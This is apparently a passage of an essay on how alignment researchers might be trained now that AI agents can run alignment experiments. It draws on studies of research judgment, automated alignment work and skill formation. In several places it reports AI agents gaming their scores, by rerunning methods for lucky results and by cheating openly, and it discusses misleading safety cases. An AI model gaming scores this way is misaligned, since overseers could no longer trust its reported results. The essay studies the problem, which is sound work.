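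So these researchers often agreed when one proposal looked much better than another, but hardly agreed otherwise. Even the 77% figure measures agreement with other people's opinions, not with how the projects would have turned out.

The study may make the field look more divided than it is. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and some proposals were outside their specialities. A mentor who has thought about a project for a month should judge it better.

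The recorded discussions also show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. An experienced mentor can correct a beginner on all of these. But in 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations, and in another 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. More reading would not settle most of those disagreements. A mentor can explain this kind of judgment to a beginner, but cannot yet show whether it was right.

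The best AI model, Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, chance alone can move a score by about ten points either way, so this is barely better than guessing. The experts also had an advantage because they could talk to each other and the models could not. On the forum LessWrong, Baig and colleagues accepted that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had conferred.

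Fable 5 did worse when both proposals answered the same question. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies only about a quarter right on the other 18. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that.

None of the other models did clearly better than chance at matching these researchers, and the lowest scored about 41%. These models included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Baig and colleagues place both among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

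### How quickly mistakes show

A badly cut gear jams as soon as someone turns it. Some alignment work corrects people almost as quickly, and AI agents are already very good at it. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set teams of five agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each agent repeated roughly these steps for up to two days:

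1. It read a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of what the other agents had tried.
2. It wrote a short paper describing a new method before seeing any results, so that it could not make up the reasoning afterwards.
3. A second AI read the code and rejected banned shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trained a small model for about half an hour on one processor.
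5. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests. It disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The score was the geometric mean, across the tests, of the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covered. A geometric mean multiplies the results instead of adding them, so a method that covers 90% of the distance on two tests and none on a third scores zero, while an ordinary average would give it 60%. An agent therefore could not win by fixing one kind of lie and ignoring another.

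The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures, including on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents covered 85% of the distance and the human researchers covered 20%.

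The contest favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each AI score was the best of about 150 attempts. But human direction did not seem to help the agents either. The 30 runs that Chen's team started from a researcher's idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

Another trial used a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model than Sonnet 5, and brought its alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%.

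A human beginner could work in the same way and get a result every hour or so, which is faster than most apprentices learned whether a casting was sound. But the score can rise even when the model has not improved. Chen's team caught the agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by luck. If a method's true score is 50 and repeated measurements typically vary by 3 points, the best of ten runs will average about 55. A beginner who reports only the best run inflates the score in the same way, perhaps without noticing.

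A good score on one test can also mislead. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other benchmarks. Similarly, General Electric's refrigerator compressors passed their endurance tests but later failed in use.

The hardest alignment problems may produce no visible failures to learn from. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers could produce a badly misleading safety case (an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) without intending to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected systematic errors on tasks that people cannot check well, whether humans or AI systems do the work.

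The errors are also likely to occur together. If five independent studies each have a 10% chance of missing a danger, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If all five rely on the same test, and there is a 10% chance that the test is unable to detect the danger, the chance that all five miss it is at least 10%. AI agents share training data and methods, and human researchers share biases, so several reassuring studies may provide little more evidence than one.

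A commenter on a LessWrong post of the same argument compared this to aircraft automation in the 1980s and 1990s. Autopilots did what their specifications required, and aircraft still flew into the ground. In the commenter's account, the field needed outside researchers who studied pilots' behavior to see that meeting the specification was the wrong goal. The comparison is about safety, not training, but it suggests that long practice in a field may not teach people to notice what the whole field has missed.

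### Theory and recipes

Linton Grinter's committee could tell colleges to build on thermodynamics because its laws would outlast any student's career. Alignment researchers also use subjects that will last, such as probability, statistics and linear algebra. But they have no equivalent of beam theory, which lets an engineer calculate the force on a support before anyone builds the beam. No established theory lets a researcher calculate, from a model and a training method, how the model will behave in an untested situation.

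They have recipes instead. Of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed to reduce flattery, 98% trained the model on its own unflattering answers, following one well-known earlier paper. For power-seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. These recipes are more like a boiler shop's rule about quarter-inch plate than the formula behind it, because they work in familiar cases but don't specify when they will stop working. Chen's team had to run an experiment to find out how an unusual method would compare. When they accepted only unusual methods, the winning one did much better than the standard recipe on power-seeking in an open-ended audit, but worse on flattery.

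*Expert Survey* is another sign of how unsettled alignment is. It asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical work on AI safety and security. They rated early warning and monitoring of AI risks as especially promising. Engineers in 1955 could have listed just as many research topics, but Grinter's committee could also name six sciences that supported most of them. Alignment researchers could probably agree that a similar list of sciences should include mathematics and how neural networks learn, but they would have trouble agreeing on the rest.

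Experiments alone may not supply the missing theory. In a discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one contributor reasons that if ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual work, training an AI mainly on experimental results will not make it a good scientist, except by luck. The same may be true of people, since someone can run a hundred tests of honesty without asking whether they measure honesty.

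### What mentors get in return

Employers already complain that alignment has too few senior people to supervise the juniors. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. AI agents could relieve this shortage of researchers but worsen the shortage of mentors.

An apprentice worked for low wages in exchange for training. A research fellow makes a similar exchange by running experiments that the mentor has no time for. The MATS stipend comes to about $37 an hour for a 40-hour week, before housing, food and computing. Chen's team estimated that running one of its AI agents costs roughly $4 an hour, not counting the processors the agent trains models on. If an agent can do most of the same experiments, the mentor has one less reason to take on a fellow.

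Surgical training went through something similar when robots arrived. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes Matt Beane's research on the change. The expert at the console could now control the operation, so trainees had less to do. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found other ways to practise. William Sellers made a similar point in Philadelphia in 1890 about what happened to apprenticeship once manufacturers had divided up the work.

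Alignment has not reached that point. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models, including those two, on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. Mentors also take fellows to find people to hire, and an agent does not help with that.

If the help that juniors provide does lose its value, training programmes could instead pay senior researchers to teach. However, many senior researchers lack time rather than money. Paying for a tenth of their time would also take away a tenth of their research, at least until the people they taught could replace it.

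### Who picks the problems

After 1945, federal money influenced which subjects engineering professors studied, and so what their students learned. AI companies and charitable funders have a similar influence on alignment. The 93 human-written proposals behind TASTE show how this works in one large programme. Full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote them for Anthropic's fellows, Baig and colleagues report. They covered three areas:

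- AI control, which aims to keep advanced systems harmless in unfamiliar or hostile situations
- model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately made misbehave so that they can study the problem
- scalable oversight, which aims to keep models honest and helpful when they know more than the people checking them.

Each project had to suit one or two people, last about four months and use no more than $15,000 of computing a month. These limits are sensible for a fellowship, but they exclude any problem that needs three years of mathematics, however important.

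Funders also choose topics. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, invited proposals on named problems in testing what AI systems can do. It expected to give between $200,000 and $5 million for projects lasting six months to two years.

This influence is weaker than Washington's was in one way, because alignment has no accrediting body. A programme can change its topics from one intake to the next, while engineering colleges had to teach set amounts of each subject for decades. It is stronger in another way, because a company such as Anthropic can propose a beginner's project, supply the mentor and offer the first job.

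Tests of research judgment could also come to influence beginners. A LessWrong reader objected that Anthropic could now train its models to do well on TASTE, one such test. A co-author replied that companies would probably try different training methods and keep those whose models scored well. The opinions of ten researchers on three areas of work could then affect what AI systems propose when beginners ask them for project ideas, as they may well do.

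The chosen topics can still be good ones. Somebody has to choose, and the people who write the lists know more than beginners do. The risk is that beginners learn to judge problems only from a selection that already suits short projects.

### What beginners could practise

AI can help people learn, or it can do the work they would have learned from. In a study of high school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Yao summarises, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse in an exam where they couldn't use it. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers also did better in practice, and did no worse in the exam.

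Yao reports similar results from adults. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied developers who were learning an unfamiliar set of programming tools. AI lowered their average score on a later quiz. Those who asked it to explain things still learned the tools, but those who had it write or fix the code did far worse. The developers chose how to use it, so the better learners may simply have asked more questions. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, Autor and colleagues (2026) found that only senior lawyers did better than the control group on a later task without AI. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them did either well or badly than in the control group.

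Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick retries after a mistake. Users with stronger signs of AI use generally improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain for a typical difference in the signs. People who had reached elite contests that ban AI showed no clear loss. Those who started in the AI era and shifted most towards these signs tended to be on higher-scoring teams at one such contest, though that result was borderline. Yao thinks the people who qualified were using AI to practise harder, while many others were using it to avoid practice. But people who solve a problem at the first attempt may simply be good at programming.

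If alignment researchers will spend much of their time supervising AI agents, these results are a reason for beginners to run some experiments themselves first. They could use AI for hints and explanations, but sometimes explain or repair an experiment without it. MATS or ARENA could add a short test of this kind and still allow AI in the rest of the course.

One objection is that the skills may not be worth the time. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on how people use AI mostly show the skills they already have rather than those they are forming, and that nobody has proved that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Yao also mentions a call centre where workers who had used an AI assistant stayed faster than before when it broke down. But doctors who had worked with AI during colonoscopies later found growths in 22.4% of examinations without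 it, down from 28.4% before its introduction. Neither the call centre workers nor the doctors were learning to do research.

*Training for Obsolescence?* (2025), an economic model of education, includes a case in which basic knowledge and advanced expertise keep their value while AI replaces the skills in between. If this happens in alignment research, employers will have little use for half-trained researchers, but someone will still have to pay for the years people must spend at that stage before they become experts.

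Checking the work of AI agents is probably a better use of a beginner's time than competing with them. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases in which the organisation Arcadia Impact ran AI agents on alignment tasks. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated openly to raise a score and often misunderstood what the task was for.

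If misreading of this kind is common, a course could give beginners the log of a finished run and ask whether its main result is real. A student might see that the winning method scored 55, find nine earlier runs of the same code, rerun it with new random settings and see the score fall back to around 50. The teacher could plant some errors so that there was something to find. But teachers can plant only the kinds of error they already know about, and Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors nobody has thought of.

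Well-measured failures are also a good place to start, if beginners learn best from quick correction. A student could spend a month reducing flattery in a small model, writing down a prediction before each run, and then move on to a problem with no score. AI agents are already better at the first task, but students can still learn from it, just as Calvin Woodward's pupils learned by turning balusters that a factory could have made better. The bigger danger is that the student never moves on, like John Wentworth's imaginary researcher Bob.

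Beginners could then practise turning a broad direction into a specific plan. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six AI models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals covered the right tasks and methods but rarely included the specific approaches researchers went on to use. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the AI ones especially low marks for their chances of success.

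People may keep an advantage in this skill for a while. But matching what a field did next is an odd measure of quality if, as Wentworth believes, the field is working on the wrong problems. It is also risky to plan several years of training around something models did badly in 2026.

When senior researchers disagree because they expect different results, a beginner could learn from the disagreement. Two mentors would each write down which of two projects they would choose, what they expected to happen and what would change their minds. The beginner would then do one of the projects and compare the results with both predictions. Over several years, these comparisons would also show which mentors predicted well, which is some evidence of whose judgment beginners should copy.

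This would take a lot of mentors' time. A fellow who now gets twelve hours with one mentor would get six with each of two, unless the programme found more mentor time. Two mentors from the same small network may also share a wrong assumption. Their predictions would then agree, and the beginner would have no reason to question them.
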